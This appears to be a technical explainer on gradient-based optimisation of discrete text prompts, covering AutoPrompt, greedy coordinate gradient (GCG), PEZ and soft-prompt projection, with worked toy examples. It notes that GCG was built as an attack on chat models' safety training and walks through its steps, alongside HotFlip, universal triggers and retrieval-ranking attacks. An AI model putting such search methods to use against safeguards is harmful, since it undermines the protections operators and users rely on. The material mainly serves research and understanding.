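# Gradient-based optimisation of discrete text and why it produces unreadable strings

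## What it means to optimise a piece of text

Optimising a piece of text means searching for the words that best make a language model produce a chosen output. People do this by hand when they reword a prompt until the answers improve. A computer can also do it, guided by the model's own arithmetic, but the resulting text often looks random. In *AUTOPROMPT*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) ran such a search on RoBERTa, a language model that fills in blanks in sentences. They wanted a short phrase to put between a film review and a blank, so that the word RoBERTa chose for the blank would show whether the review was favourable. The best phrase they found was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally".

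That phrase sorted reviews more accurately than "this movie was", a prompt the researchers wrote before running the search so that its results could not influence them. The comparison was slightly uneven because the handwritten prompt used two answer words picked by hand, "terrible" and "fantastic", while a program chose which words would count as praise or blame for the other prompt. Even so, it is hard to imagine anyone arriving at the winning phrase by intuition, and Shin and colleagues list the lack of interpretability among their method's limitations.

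To see how a search can arrive at such a phrase, it helps to know what a language model receives in place of words.

### Tokens, embeddings and one-hot vectors

Before text reaches a model, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, fixed units that are whole words or parts of words. In the textbook chapter *Words and Tokens*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example of "lower", which a tokeniser can split into "low" and "er" even if the word was not in its training data. The complete list of tokens is the model's vocabulary, and it usually has between 50,000 and 200,000 entries. The cuts can depend on details that a human reader would ignore. In one widely used vocabulary, "anyhow" is a single token in the middle of a sentence, but with a capital at the start it becomes "Any" plus "how".

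There are too many possible strings to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ strings of five tokens, and a computer testing a million of them every second would need about ten billion years. A search therefore needs information about which strings to try, and that information has to come from the numbers inside the model.

Those numbers start with the embedding, the vector (a list of numbers) that stands for a token at the model's input. In the original version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, each embedding had 512 numbers. The model stores them all in one big table, the embedding matrix, with a row for each token. Here is an invented vocabulary of four tokens with embeddings of only two numbers:

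| Token | One-hot vector | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.2) |
| dull | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (−0.8, 0.1) |
| film | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.1, 0.7) |
| very | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0.3, −0.5) |

The middle column shows tokens as one-hot vectors. Each vector is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. The gradient methods depend on this notation, even though it takes 49,999 zeros to represent a single token from a vocabulary of 50,000.

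### The task loss and its gradient

A search also needs a score to lower, called the task loss. This is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the wanted output. If the wanted word after some prompt is "fantastic" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. At a probability of 0.8 the loss is about 0.2, and at a probability of 1 it is zero. For a task like sorting reviews, the search averages the loss over many reviews with known labels.

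The same method works for targets other than an output word. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) searches for text that most strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. A feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors that seems to represent something in the input. The score that the search raises is the strength of the feature's activation.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that goes into the calculation. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes when that number changes slightly. Suppose the prompt contains "film", and the gradient for the two numbers in its embedding is (−2, 1). Then raising the first number by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.02, and raising the second by 0.01 raises it by about 0.01.

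The gradient would be nearly enough to optimise an image, because a pixel can become slightly redder. Text is harder to optimise because the vocabulary has no tokens between "film" and "good", so slightly increasing the first number in a token's vector produces a vector that no token has. Looking up a row in a table also has no slope, because row numbers are whole numbers and there is no row 2.9.

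The way round the second difficulty is an identity. Multiply a one-hot vector by the embedding matrix, and the zeros wipe out every row except the chosen one. For "film" the sum is

0 × (0.9, 0.2) + 0 × (−0.8, 0.1) + 1 × (0.1, 0.7) + 0 × (0.3, −0.5) = (0.1, 0.7),

which is exactly the row that a lookup would have fetched. Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *Transformers* presents this as just another way to think about the lookup. For a search it matters a good deal, because, as Cardoso and colleagues point out, indexing into a table is not differentiable and multiplication is. Nothing in the formula requires the entries to be 0 or 1. The formula gives an answer for 0.99 of "film" and 0.01 of "good" as well, and so the loss has a slope with respect to every entry of the one-hot vector, including the entries for tokens that are not in the prompt.

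We get each token's slope by multiplying its embedding by the gradient, number by number, and adding the results. "Good" gets 0.9 × (−2) + 0.2 × 1 = −1.6, "dull" gets 1.7, "film" 0.5 and "very" −1.1. Replacing "film" with "good" changes the entry for "film" from 1 to 0 and the entry for "good" from 0 to 1, so the predicted change in loss, called the first-order estimate of the swap, is −1.6 − 0.5 = −2.1. Replacing "film" with "very" would lower the loss by a predicted 1.6, and replacing it with "dull" would raise it by 1.2. A single backward pass, the calculation that runs from the loss back to the input, gives the slopes for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the prompt. This takes far less computation than running the model once for each swap.

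The estimate can be badly wrong, though. If the loss before the swap was 1.6, a fall of 2.1 would take it below zero, which is impossible for the negative logarithm of a probability. The error arises because the slope is accurate only very close to "film", and the loss may curve between there and "good". A careful search therefore uses the estimate to choose which swaps to try, then runs the model to find the actual loss after each one.

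*Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) describes this geometrically. Real text lies only at the corners of a high-dimensional cube, where each position in the prompt has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The gradient at one corner gives the slope of the objective towards the others. Some methods also search away from the corners. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), which tries to recover the input that led to a given output, starts with every entry equal, so each position holds an even blend of the whole vocabulary. In the toy vocabulary, that blend has the embedding (0.125, 0.125). The model can compute an output from it, although it corresponds to no text.

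### Hard prompts and soft prompts

A hard prompt is made of real tokens, while a soft prompt is made of free vectors in embedding space, which need not match any token. Soft prompts suit gradient-based optimisation because any small step produces another valid soft prompt. However, *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018) warned that vectors optimised in this way may not be even close to the embeddings of real words. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) adds two practical problems. Nobody can type a soft prompt into a chat window or any other interface that accepts only text, and a soft prompt found on one model is of no use on another whose embeddings have a different length or meaning. Hard prompts avoid both problems because they can be used wherever text is accepted.

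A hard prompt is made of real tokens, which guarantees only that one can write it down and pronounce most of it. It need not be readable, as the hard prompt "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" shows. Some of the literature nevertheless equates "hard" with "readable". Wen and colleagues describe the prompts that their search finds as human-readable and, in the same sentence, as a mix of real words and gibberish.

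### Perplexity, readability and faithfulness

A string is readable if a person can understand it. A search cannot ask a person at every step, so researchers usually measure the string's perplexity instead, which is how improbable the text is, per token, under a language model. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and perplexity is the product of these probabilities raised to the power −1/N, where N is the number of tokens. Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *N-gram Language Models* gives the example of a language with three colour words and the text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3, the number of equally likely choices at each step. A model that gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89.

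So perplexity depends on the model as well as on the text. It measures how expected a text is, which is only loosely related to whether the text makes sense. "Red red red red blue" has low perplexity under the second model, while a language model may assign low probability to every word in a line of good poetry that a human reader understands easily. Still, fluent text mostly scores low and scrambled text mostly scores high, and perplexity takes little compute to calculate. Cardoso and colleagues use its logarithm, the average cross-entropy, to penalise text that isn't fluent. This penalty acts as a prior, a score for how plausible a prompt is before taking into account how well it does on the task.

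A string can be readable even if its plain meaning has nothing to do with its effect. A readable string is faithful when it affects the model in the way its plain meaning would lead a reader to expect. Suppose a search for a prompt that sorts film reviews returns "Translate the review into French." The sentence is easy to understand and has low perplexity, but when it follows a review, the model answers "positive" or "negative" and is nearly always right. The prompt is not faithful, because something other than the request for a translation produces the behaviour. A person who saw only the prompt would be confident and wrong about what the model was going to do, which is arguably worse than having no expectation at all. There is little danger of this with "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", because it has no plain meaning to mislead a reader.

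Khashabi and colleagues produced something close to this in experiments. They trained soft prompts that did one task well while the nearest real tokens described another. Unlike in the invented case, the model's input was the vectors themselves, and the misleading text was only the researchers' translation of them. The result therefore shows that a readable translation of a soft prompt can be unfaithful, but not whether a search over real tokens often ends in readable but unfaithful strings.

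### Ways to search, and why readability matters

There are three main ways to search for a good hard prompt. The first is to use the gradient to choose token swaps, as AutoPrompt does. The best-known example is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which shortlists swaps by their first-order estimates, tests a random batch from the shortlist and keeps the best. The second is to optimise free vectors and then project each one onto the embedding of a real token, usually the nearest. The third is to generate candidate text with a language model and use the task loss only to choose among the candidates. In practice researchers mix these approaches. In the method of Cardoso and colleagues, on average, half the swaps use tokens selected by the gradient and half use tokens that are likely under the model at that point in the text.

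How much readability matters depends on what the text is for. If it is an instruction, such as a prompt for sorting reviews, an unreadable string may work perfectly well, though the user may care later if it fails on a new kind of review and offers no clue to the reason. The text can also serve as an explanation. Cardoso and colleagues construct text that activates a feature because they want to learn what the feature responds to, and they learn little from a string that activates it strongly but means nothing to them. Or the text may be a hypothesis, a statement about the world that people are meant to evaluate and then use to make predictions. Imitative generalisation, a proposal for training AI systems, relies on a search for such hypotheses. An unreadable explanation or hypothesis is useless however well it scores, because people have to understand it to use it.

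## Swapping tokens with the help of the gradient

The calculation that gave −2.1 for replacing "film" with "good" works for any two tokens and for embeddings of any length. Researchers have built search methods on it that differ mainly in how much they rely on the result before running the model to check it.

### The first-order estimate

Let e be the embedding of the current token and e′ the embedding of a possible replacement. Picture a straight line from e to e′. The points in between belong to no token, but the model can still compute a loss at each of them. At the start of the line the loss changes at a rate of g · (e′ − e), where g is the gradient at e and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If that rate held all the way to e′, the total change would be

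L(e′) − L(e) ≈ g · (e′ − e).

This is the general form of the first-order estimate, and for "film" and "good" it gives −2.1 again.

The estimate uses only the loss's rate of change at e, the start of the line, but the true change depends on the average rate along the whole line. The gradient at e contains no information about how the rate changes further along, so the estimate alone gives no indication of its accuracy.

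The term g · e is the same for every replacement at a given position, so a search that compares candidates for a single position can drop it and rank them by g · e′, as Shin and colleagues do in AutoPrompt. A search that compares swaps at different positions has to keep the term, because each position has its own g and e.

A single backward pass gives a gradient for every position in the prompt, because all positions share the calculation from the loss back to the input. The search then multiplies each position's gradient by every row of the embedding matrix. With a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this yields a million estimates, one for each way of changing a single token. Finding the true loss for all of these changes would take a million runs of the model. The extra multiplications take little compute. Shin and colleagues point out that one position requires as many of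 them as the model already performs at its output to score every token in the vocabulary.

A small invented loss shows how the estimate can mislead a search and still be worth having. Suppose that embeddings have two numbers, x and y, and that

L(x, y) = −x + 0.5y + 0.6x².

The current token sits at (0, 0), where the loss is 0. The slope in the x direction is −1 + 1.2x, which is −1 at this point, and the slope in the y direction is 0.5 everywhere. The gradient is therefore (−1, 0.5), and the vocabulary offers three replacements:

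| Replacement | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | −2 | +0.4 |
| (1, −1) | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| (0, 1) | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The token at (2, 0) has the best estimated change in loss, but swapping it in makes the loss worse. As x goes from 0 to 2, the x slope climbs from −1 to +1.4, so the loss first falls and then rises. The average slope is +0.2, which over a distance of 2 raises the loss by 0.4. For the token at (1, −1), the estimate is too optimistic but has the right sign. For the token at (0, 1), it is exact, because x doesn't change and the loss is linear in y.

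A search that made the swap with the best estimate, without checking, would move to (2, 0) and increase the loss. Testing the two candidates with the best estimates would show that the second lowers the loss by 0.9, with no need to test (0, 1). This saves almost no work with three candidates, but with a million the search would be infeasible without it.

### From HotFlip to AutoPrompt

Cardoso and colleagues trace the estimate to HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018. HotFlip changed single characters in a text classifier's input to make the classifier give a wrong answer. The formula works for both characters and tokens, and later work has mostly used tokens.

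In its simplest form, the method computes the estimate for every position and every replacement, makes the one swap with the best estimate, and repeats. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses this version to alter one model's written reasoning so that another model learns less from copying it. The aim there is to raise a loss, so the best swap is the one with the largest predicted increase. Each swap takes one forward and one backward pass, which is about as little computation as a gradient search can use, but the same rule leads directly to (2, 0) in the example above.

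A year after HotFlip, which tailored its changes to one input at a time, Wallace and colleagues (2019) looked for universal triggers, short strings that change a model's output on many different inputs. Their search attaches the same tokens to every example in a batch and averages the loss. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the estimate ranks tokens by their predicted effect across the whole batch, and a token that helps on one example but hurts on nine others ranks lower. Wallace and colleagues also ran the model on the shortlisted tokens before choosing among them.

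Both methods were meant to make models fail. Shin and colleagues kept the shared string and most of the search, but used them to find out what a model could already do. They worked with RoBERTa and a similar model, BERT, and left the weights of both untouched. AutoPrompt runs as follows:

1. Fill every position of the prompt with the marker that stands for a blank.
2. Attach the prompt to a batch of labelled reviews, run the model forwards and backwards, and take the gradient at one position of the prompt.
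3. Multiply this gradient by every embedding in the vocabulary and shortlist the k tokens with the best estimates.
4. Put each shortlisted token into that position in turn and run the model on a second batch of reviews.
5. Keep the token that gives the correct labels the highest probability.
6. Score the new prompt on a further set of reviews, then return to step 2. When the search ends, use the prompt that scored best in any round.

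Each round takes one forward and one backward pass to make the shortlist and k forward passes to test it, with each pass covering a whole batch. Shin and colleagues tried k = 10 and k = 100 for sorting reviews, which makes 11 or 101 forward passes per round before the scoring in step 6. Using a second batch in step 4 is sensible because a token can look good by luck on the reviews that produced its estimate.

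They also needed a way to turn the word in the blank into a label. They trained a small classifier on the model's internal vector at the blank, used it to score every word in the vocabulary, and took the top few words for each label. A label's probability is the sum of its words' probabilities. In their illustration, the words that count as praise are "marvelous", "Cris" and "philanthrop", so the words chosen for a label can be as odd as the prompt.

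On SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of the test sentences correctly with the prompt from the search and 85.2% with the handwritten one. The gap was much larger for BERT, at 82.3% against 63.2%. Random guessing would get about half right, so the handwritten prompt hardly worked for BERT. Fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights on labelled examples, did better than either prompt, with 96.7% for RoBERTa and 93.5% for BERT. For the search, Shin and colleagues tried every combination of two shortlist sizes, three numbers of label words and four prompt lengths, which took two days on eight graphics processors.

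The method did well on factual questions too. With its prompts, the model's first choice was correct 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier result using a single prompt. It did less well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On a version of that test with equal numbers of each label, RoBERTa reached 69.3% with a prompt, while a fine-tuned BERT reached 84.0%.

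These models have 110 million and 355 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. They also don't show how much the gradient helped. AutoPrompt beat a handwritten prompt after testing a great many candidates, and a search that tested as many random tokens might have beaten that prompt too. Measuring the gradient's contribution requires comparing the swaps it suggests with swaps chosen another way.

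### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) in 2023 as an attack on the safety training of chat models, but the algorithm works for any target whose loss has a gradient. AutoPrompt picks one position and then tests tokens for it, whereas GCG shortlists tokens for every position and tests a random sample of swaps from all of them. GCG can therefore use a step to change a different position when no swap at one position would lower the loss.

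Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, used GCG to look for strings that make small chat models answer English questions in German. A plain request would usually do the job, but the experiment makes a convenient example. The loss was the negative log-probability that the answer would open with "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" ("Here is my answer in German:"). With Akar's settings, the steps are:

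1. Start with a string of fixed length. Akar added 20 copies of "x" to the end of the question.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards once, which gives an estimate for every token at every position.
3. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the best estimates. With k = 256 and 20 positions, there are 5,120 swaps on the shortlists.
4. Make B copies of the current string. In each copy, pick a position at random and put in a random token from that position's shortlist. Akar used B = 512.
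5. Run the model forwards on every copy to find its true loss.
6. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and return to step 2, in this case for 250 steps.

Each step takes one backward pass and B + 1 forward passes, so a full run takes 250 backward passes and 128,250 forward passes. Nearly all the computation goes into testing swaps. A longer target sentence adds little computation, because a single forward pass gives the probability of every token in it. Each step tests at most a tenth of the shortlisted swaps. If the vocabulary had 50,000 tokens, that would be about one in two thousand of all possible single-token changes.

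The candidates in step 6 don't include the current string, so if all 512 copies are worse, the search moves to the least bad one and the loss goes up. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) follow the same rule in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, which extends GCG to develop several prompts at once and adds a term for fluency. With one prompt and no fluency term, their algorithm is GCG.

Another practical problem is that GCG works on a list of tokens, but a user pastes the result into a chat window as text, which the tokeniser may split differently. If the search puts the token "any" before the token "how", the tokeniser may read the text back as the single token "anyhow", and the model then receives an input that the search never tested. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), a study of passages optimised to rank highly in search engines, tokenises each candidate again before testing it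 and discards any whose tokens change.

Akar ran GCG separately on each of 30 English prompts, with a loss that targeted a German opening, and then checked the language of the full answers. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, answered in German 36.7% of the time, and Qwen3-1.7B, from Alibaba, did so 83.3% of the time. Akar then kept the search but changed the loss, so that the search looked for a string that would reproduce a set of internal activations. These had been recorded while Akar pushed the model towards German by adding a vector to its internal state. The rates rose to 86.7% for Gemma and 96.7% for Qwen. Akar had tried only one German opening for the original loss and suggests that others might have done better, but the difference of 50 percentage points on Gemma illustrates that the results depend on the choice of loss, and producing a German opening is not quite the same goal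 as producing a German answer.

Finding a string that works on many prompts takes more compute. As with universal triggers, the search combines the gradients from all the prompts, and it also tests every candidate on every prompt. With 20 prompts and 512 candidates, that is 10,240 forward passes per step. In Akar's multi-prompt runs, the activation loss improved mostly early on and changed little after about 100 steps.

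GCG also usually takes longer to settle when it has more tokens to adjust, according to *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024). The paper uses GCG to find the shortest prompt that makes a model reproduce a given passage word for word, reasoning that if a few tokens can bring out a long passage, the model has probably memorised it. To allow for the slower search, it runs 200 steps at the first prompt length and 20% more each time the prompt grows.

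### How well the estimate predicts real changes

Cardoso and colleagues tested the estimate directly on Gemma 2 2B. They targeted 50 features inside the model and counted a swap as good if it made the feature activate more strongly. For each feature, they replayed the most and the least successful of the earlier GCG runs. At each recorded prompt, they drew 64 swaps from gradient shortlists of 1,024 tokens and 64 from tokens to which the model assigned high probability at that point in the text. They then checked where the swaps that actually increased the activation stood in the gradient's ranking.

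Swaps from the bottom of a shortlist improved the prompt almost as often as swaps from the top. But the highest ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain, because an occasional top-ranked token improved the prompt much more than the others did.

The estimate looked better when Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the entire vocabulary, because more of the improvements then came from tokens that the gradient ranked highly. This suggests that the estimate can separate a promising thousand tokens from the much larger, less promising remainder, but is poor at ordering tokens within that thousand. GCG's design suits this quite well. It draws a random batch from the shortlists, which would be wasteful if the ranking within them were reliable, but following an unreliable ranking strictly would gain little.

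Among tokens to which the model assigned high probability, many of the swaps that helped were near the top of the gradient's ranking, but a second cluster was at the very bottom. These were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. A search that uses the gradient to shortlist tokens would almost never try them, which is a good reason to take some candidates from another source.

Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Homotopy*, were more critical of token gradients. They found that using gradients to choose tokens was only marginally better than choosing at random, and attributed this to tokens lying too far apart for a linear estimate to be accurate.

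Cardoso and colleagues compared whole searches, running GCG against a method that uses no gradients and builds its string by adding tokens that the model considers likely. On 486 features, GCG found the stronger activation 56.4% of the time. It did better on features in the model's early layers, while the other method did slightly better in the last ones. The two searches tested different numbers of candidates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient. Still, if the gradient were a large advantage, the margin would probably be wider.

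Averaging gradients taken at several tokens can improve the estimate. The true change in loss depends on the average slope between two tokens, and slopes measured at other tokens give some idea of how the loss curves. In the invented example, the x slope is +1.4 at the first replacement, +0.2 at the second and −1 at the third, which averages to +0.2, while the y slope is always 0.5. The averaged gradient (0.2, 0.5) gives the replacements scores of 0.4, −0.3 and 0.5, so the token at (1, −1) now correctly ranks first. The example overstates how well the method works, because the average includes the tokens being ranked, and a real search can sample only a few out of tens of thousands.

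*GASLITEing the Retrieval* reports evidence that this averaging helps. Its search averages the gradient over random substitutions in the passage, and removing the parts of the algorithm one by one showed that averaging was one of the parts that mattered most. The extra backward passes add relatively little time, because the search spends most of its time on testing anyway. *GPT, But Backwards* includes a method called ARCA that also averages gradients over random substitutions, and it did slightly worse than GCG at recovering a model's input from its output. But ARCA, unlike GCG, also works through the prompt from left to right, so it's hard to say whether the averaging caused the worse result.

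Even with a perfect estimate, GCG can get stuck because it changes one token at a time. Suppose the hidden input is "not bad" and the search currently has "very good". Both are favourable, so their outputs may be fairly similar. Changing "very" to "not" gives "not good", and changing "good" to "bad" gives "very bad". The search needs both swaps to reach the answer, but either one alone probably makes the output match less well. A string like "very good" is a local minimum, where every one-token swap increases the loss even though better strings exist further away.

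Thompson and colleagues report that GCG and their extension of it frequently get stuck in local minima. They ran the extension 60 times on one neuron in Pythia-12B, an openly available language model, starting from different random strings. The highest activation it reached in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. To help the search escape local minima, they restart it every 30 steps, keeping one prompt and discarding the others. This makes the results worse at first, but they usually surpass their earlier level within about ten steps.

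The starting string explains only part of the variation in GCG's results. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times on harder features from two fixed starting prompts, one made of random tokens and one written by a language model. The written prompt led to the stronger result in 62% of the comparisons. But even runs from the same prompt gave different results, because GCG picks its candidates at random. The typical gap between the best and worst of these runs was a fifth of the highest activation that ordinary text produces for the feature. Anyone using GCG should therefore run it more than once, and a single failed run is weak evidence that no good string exists.

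When a search tries to recover a hidden input, its result can be compared with the correct answer. In most other applications nobody knows the best possible string, so it is hard to judge how far short a search has fallen. *GPT, But Backwards* tested recovery on random strings of one to ten tokens. The searches used the scores that a small model, TinyStories-33M, gave to every possible next token. The paper set GCG's number of steps so that its computing time would be similar to that of the paper's own method, which also uses gradients but lets each position hold a blend of tokens during the search. GCG recovered 11.8% of the inputs exactly and put an average of 29.1% of the tokens in the right place. The paper's method recovered 79.5% of the inputs exactly.

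When the searches had only the text of the output to work from, all of them did badly. GCG scored 1.7% and the best method 3.6%. So GCG's low score in the easier setting doesn't mean it would trail by as much everywhere. But the easier setting clearly provided the information needed to find the input, and GCG mostly failed to use it. The authors suspect that this is because GCG measures the gradient only at real tokens, and that a search gets more information from the gradient when it can also move through the space between them.

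## Optimising vectors and projecting them back to tokens

A search through continuous embedding space can compute a gradient at any point and take steps of any size. It can find good vectors fairly easily, but they usually don't correspond to any tokens, and converting them into equally good text is harder.

### Soft prompt tuning

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, described what became the usual way to train a soft prompt. They used T5, a family of Google language models that take in one text and produce another, and left the models' weights unchanged. To make a soft prompt for one task, they put 100 trainable vectors before the embeddings of the input text, computed the task loss on labelled examples, and used its gradient to adjust those vectors for up to 30,000 steps.

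The largest T5 has 11 billion parameters, while a soft prompt of five vectors for it contains only 20,480 numbers, or 4,096 per vector. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of English comprehension, soft prompts for this model scored as well as fine-tuning all its parameters. Fine-tuning was better on smaller models. The largest model also did well with a soft prompt of one vector.

A five-token soft prompt can be any point in a space of 20,480 dimensions, but only isolated points in that space are hard prompts, so the best soft prompt is unlikely to be text.

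Lester and colleagues looked up the tokens nearest to each trained vector, measuring nearness by the angle between vectors. The five nearest tokens tended to be closely related, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", or several forms of "technology". Random vectors gave no such clusters. But the researchers could make little sense of the nearest tokens when they read them in order. Some tokens did hint at the task. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, words like "science" and "technology" came up often, and about a fifth of the questions were about nature or science.

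### Why the nearest token can be a bad choice

The obvious way to turn a soft prompt into text is to project each vector onto the nearest token after training. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, report that this produces gibberish and loses all of the soft prompt's improvement. They suggest that tokens are so sparse in the large embedding space that even the nearest one is probably far away. They also suggest that the model may behave erratically on vectors between tokens, because it received only the embeddings of real tokens during its training.

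There would be a problem even if the loss were perfectly smooth, because ordinary distance treats all directions alike and the loss does not. Suppose that embeddings have two numbers, x and y, and that

L(x, y) = (x − 1)² + 25(y − 1)².

The best soft prompt is at (1, 1), where the loss is 0. The vocabulary has two tokens:

| Token | Embedding | Distance from (1, 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.4) | 0.6 | 9 |
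| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Projection picks A because it is nearer, although its loss is nine times that of B. A's error is entirely in y and B's is entirely in x, and an error in y adds 25 times as much loss as an equal error in x. A real model has hundreds or thousands of directions, so the same mistake can arise in many ways.

One remedy is to test several nearby tokens before choosing. In the example, testing two is enough to find B. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used this method to try to recover ten-token passages from web pages, given only the internal vectors from the last layer of GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model. For each position, they optimised a free vector until the model's internal vector matched the known one. They then tried tokens in order of distance from the free vector, starting with the closest, and kept the first that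 gave a match.

With 1,000 optimisation steps per position and up to 2,000 candidate tokens, they recovered 66.9% of the passages exactly. With 2,000 steps and up to 10,000 candidates, they recovered 97.5%. They attribute the improvement to the wider choice of candidates, but they also recovered about 84% with 2,000 steps and the original limit of 2,000 candidates, so the longer optimisation probably accounts for about half the improvement. When the method chose the wrong token, the right one was usually near the top of the list. Most of the errors were on common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours.

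Słowikowski and Majewski also ran an earlier method, SIPIT, which projects after every optimisation step, tests the resulting token and rules it out if it fails. It recovered all 100 passages they tried and was 27 times faster than their own method with the smaller budget, mostly because it stops as soon as it finds a match. For this task, checking real tokens throughout the search worked better than checking them only at the end.

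But this task is unusually easy for projection. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the search can settle the first token before it starts on the second, and an exact match confirms that a token is right. A search for a prompt that sorts film reviews has neither advantage. The tokens affect the answer jointly, so trying every combination of ten candidates at each of eight positions would mean testing 100 million prompts, and no exact match would confirm that the best prompt had been found.

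### Taking the gradient at real tokens

The method of Wen and colleagues, called PEZ, also checks real tokens throughout, but it keeps a record of where the gradient has been pushing. It works like this:

1. Set up a continuous copy of the prompt, with one vector for each position. At the start, these are the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens.
2. Project each vector onto the nearest token, without changing the continuous copy.
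3. Run the model on the projected tokens and a batch of examples, and compute the gradient of the loss at those tokens.
4. Multiply this gradient by the learning rate and subtract the result from the continuous copy.
5. Return to step 2. After the last round, project once more and output the tokens.

Step 4 is unusual because it applies a gradient measured at one point to a different point. The example above shows why this can help. Suppose the continuous copy is at the soft optimum, (1, 1), where the nearest token is A. The gradient of the loss is (2(x − 1), 50(y − 1)), which equals (0, −30) at A. With a learning rate of 0.02, the copy moves by (0, 0.6) to (1, 1.6). It is now 1.2 away from A and about 1.17 away from B, so the next projection gives B, and the loss falls from 9 to 1. The gradient at the copy itself was zero, so using that instead would have left the search at A.

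A simpler search would discard the continuous copy and continue from the projected token. Starting at A, the same gradient step leads to (1, 1), where the nearest token is A again, so the search would never leave A. Wen and colleagues describe this stagnation in methods that project after each step, and say that avoiding it can take a lot of learning-rate tuning. In PEZ, the steps add up in the continuous copy until it is closer to another token. The idea comes from training neural networks whose weights can take only a few values, where keeping a continuous copy of the weights had given more accurate networks.

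PEZ may not settle on the better token, however. The gradient at B is (−2, 0), so the next step takes the copy to (1.04, 1.6), which is equally far from A and B. One more step in that direction would bring back A. The last prompt may therefore be worse than an earlier one, so it makes sense to keep the best prompt found. To do this in their experiments on sorting text, Wen and colleagues checked the prompts on held-out examples every 100 steps.

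Their best-known experiments are on images. They used CLIP, a model that converts both text and images into vectors, with similar vectors for a picture and its caption. The loss was 1 minus the cosine similarity between the prompt's vector and that of a target image. PEZ ran for 3,000 steps to find an eight-token prompt, which the researchers then gave to Stable Diffusion, an image generator that uses the same text encoder. To judge how close the new image was to the target, they used a larger CLIP model that had played no part in the search. They took 100 images from each of four collections and averaged the scores over five runs:

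| Method | Web images (LAION) | Everyday photos (MS COCO) | Celebrity portraits (Celeb-A) | AI-generated art (Lexica.art) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ, 8 tokens | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| Projecting after every step, 8 tokens | 0.689 | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.702 |
| Soft prompt, 8 vectors | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |

The soft prompts in the bottom row were never projected to tokens, so their low scores don't show that PEZ overcomes the projection problem. Wen and colleagues attribute those scores to soft prompts transferring badly from CLIP to Stable Diffusion. The middle row is the more useful comparison, and there PEZ leads by less than 0.01 in every column. The continuous copy seems to have helped only slightly on this task.

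These prompts mixed gibberish with real words that described the image. For a picture of a campfire under the night sky, the prompt contained "milkyway" and "campfire". Some prompts also contained emoji, one of which seemed to represent the trees and colours in a picture. Longer prompts always reduced the training loss but did not always give better images. Prompts of 16 tokens worked best, which suggests that the extra tokens in longer prompts were fitted to peculiarities of the CLIP model used in the search.

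The experiments on sorting text give a better idea of the cost of using real tokens. Here Wen and colleagues tested soft prompts on the model that had produced them, GPT-2 Large. All the prompts were ten tokens or vectors long, and the figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Task | PEZ | Projecting after every step | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 88.1 | 87.6 | 93.4 |
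| Product reviews (Amazon) | 87.7 | 87.8 | 94.7 |
| News topics (AGNews) | 77.1 | 74.4 | 92.8 |

On news topics, the model got 58.3% right with only a fixed template and no optimised prompt, so PEZ achieved a little over half of the soft prompt's improvement. The remaining gap may not all be due to PEZ. Nobody knows how well the best possible ten-token text would do, and it may fall well short of the soft prompt.

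Patel and colleagues tested PEZ on BoolQ with the smallest T5. The best soft prompt scored 62%, while PEZ scored 38%, the same as no prompt, and they concluded that PEZ had failed to converge. But the two scores add up to 100%, which would happen if the model always answered "yes" with the soft prompt and always answered "no" otherwise. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about either method.

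The input-recovery test in *GPT, But Backwards* is more informative. PEZ recovered 14.1% of the random inputs exactly, slightly more than GCG. A plain gradient search over free vectors recovered 24.6%, so taking the gradient at real tokens did not improve recovery on this test.

### Keeping a probability for every token

A search can store a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position, instead of a free vector. The model then receives the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. This limits the search to blends of real tokens and gives a natural way to convert the result into text, by choosing the most probable token at each position.

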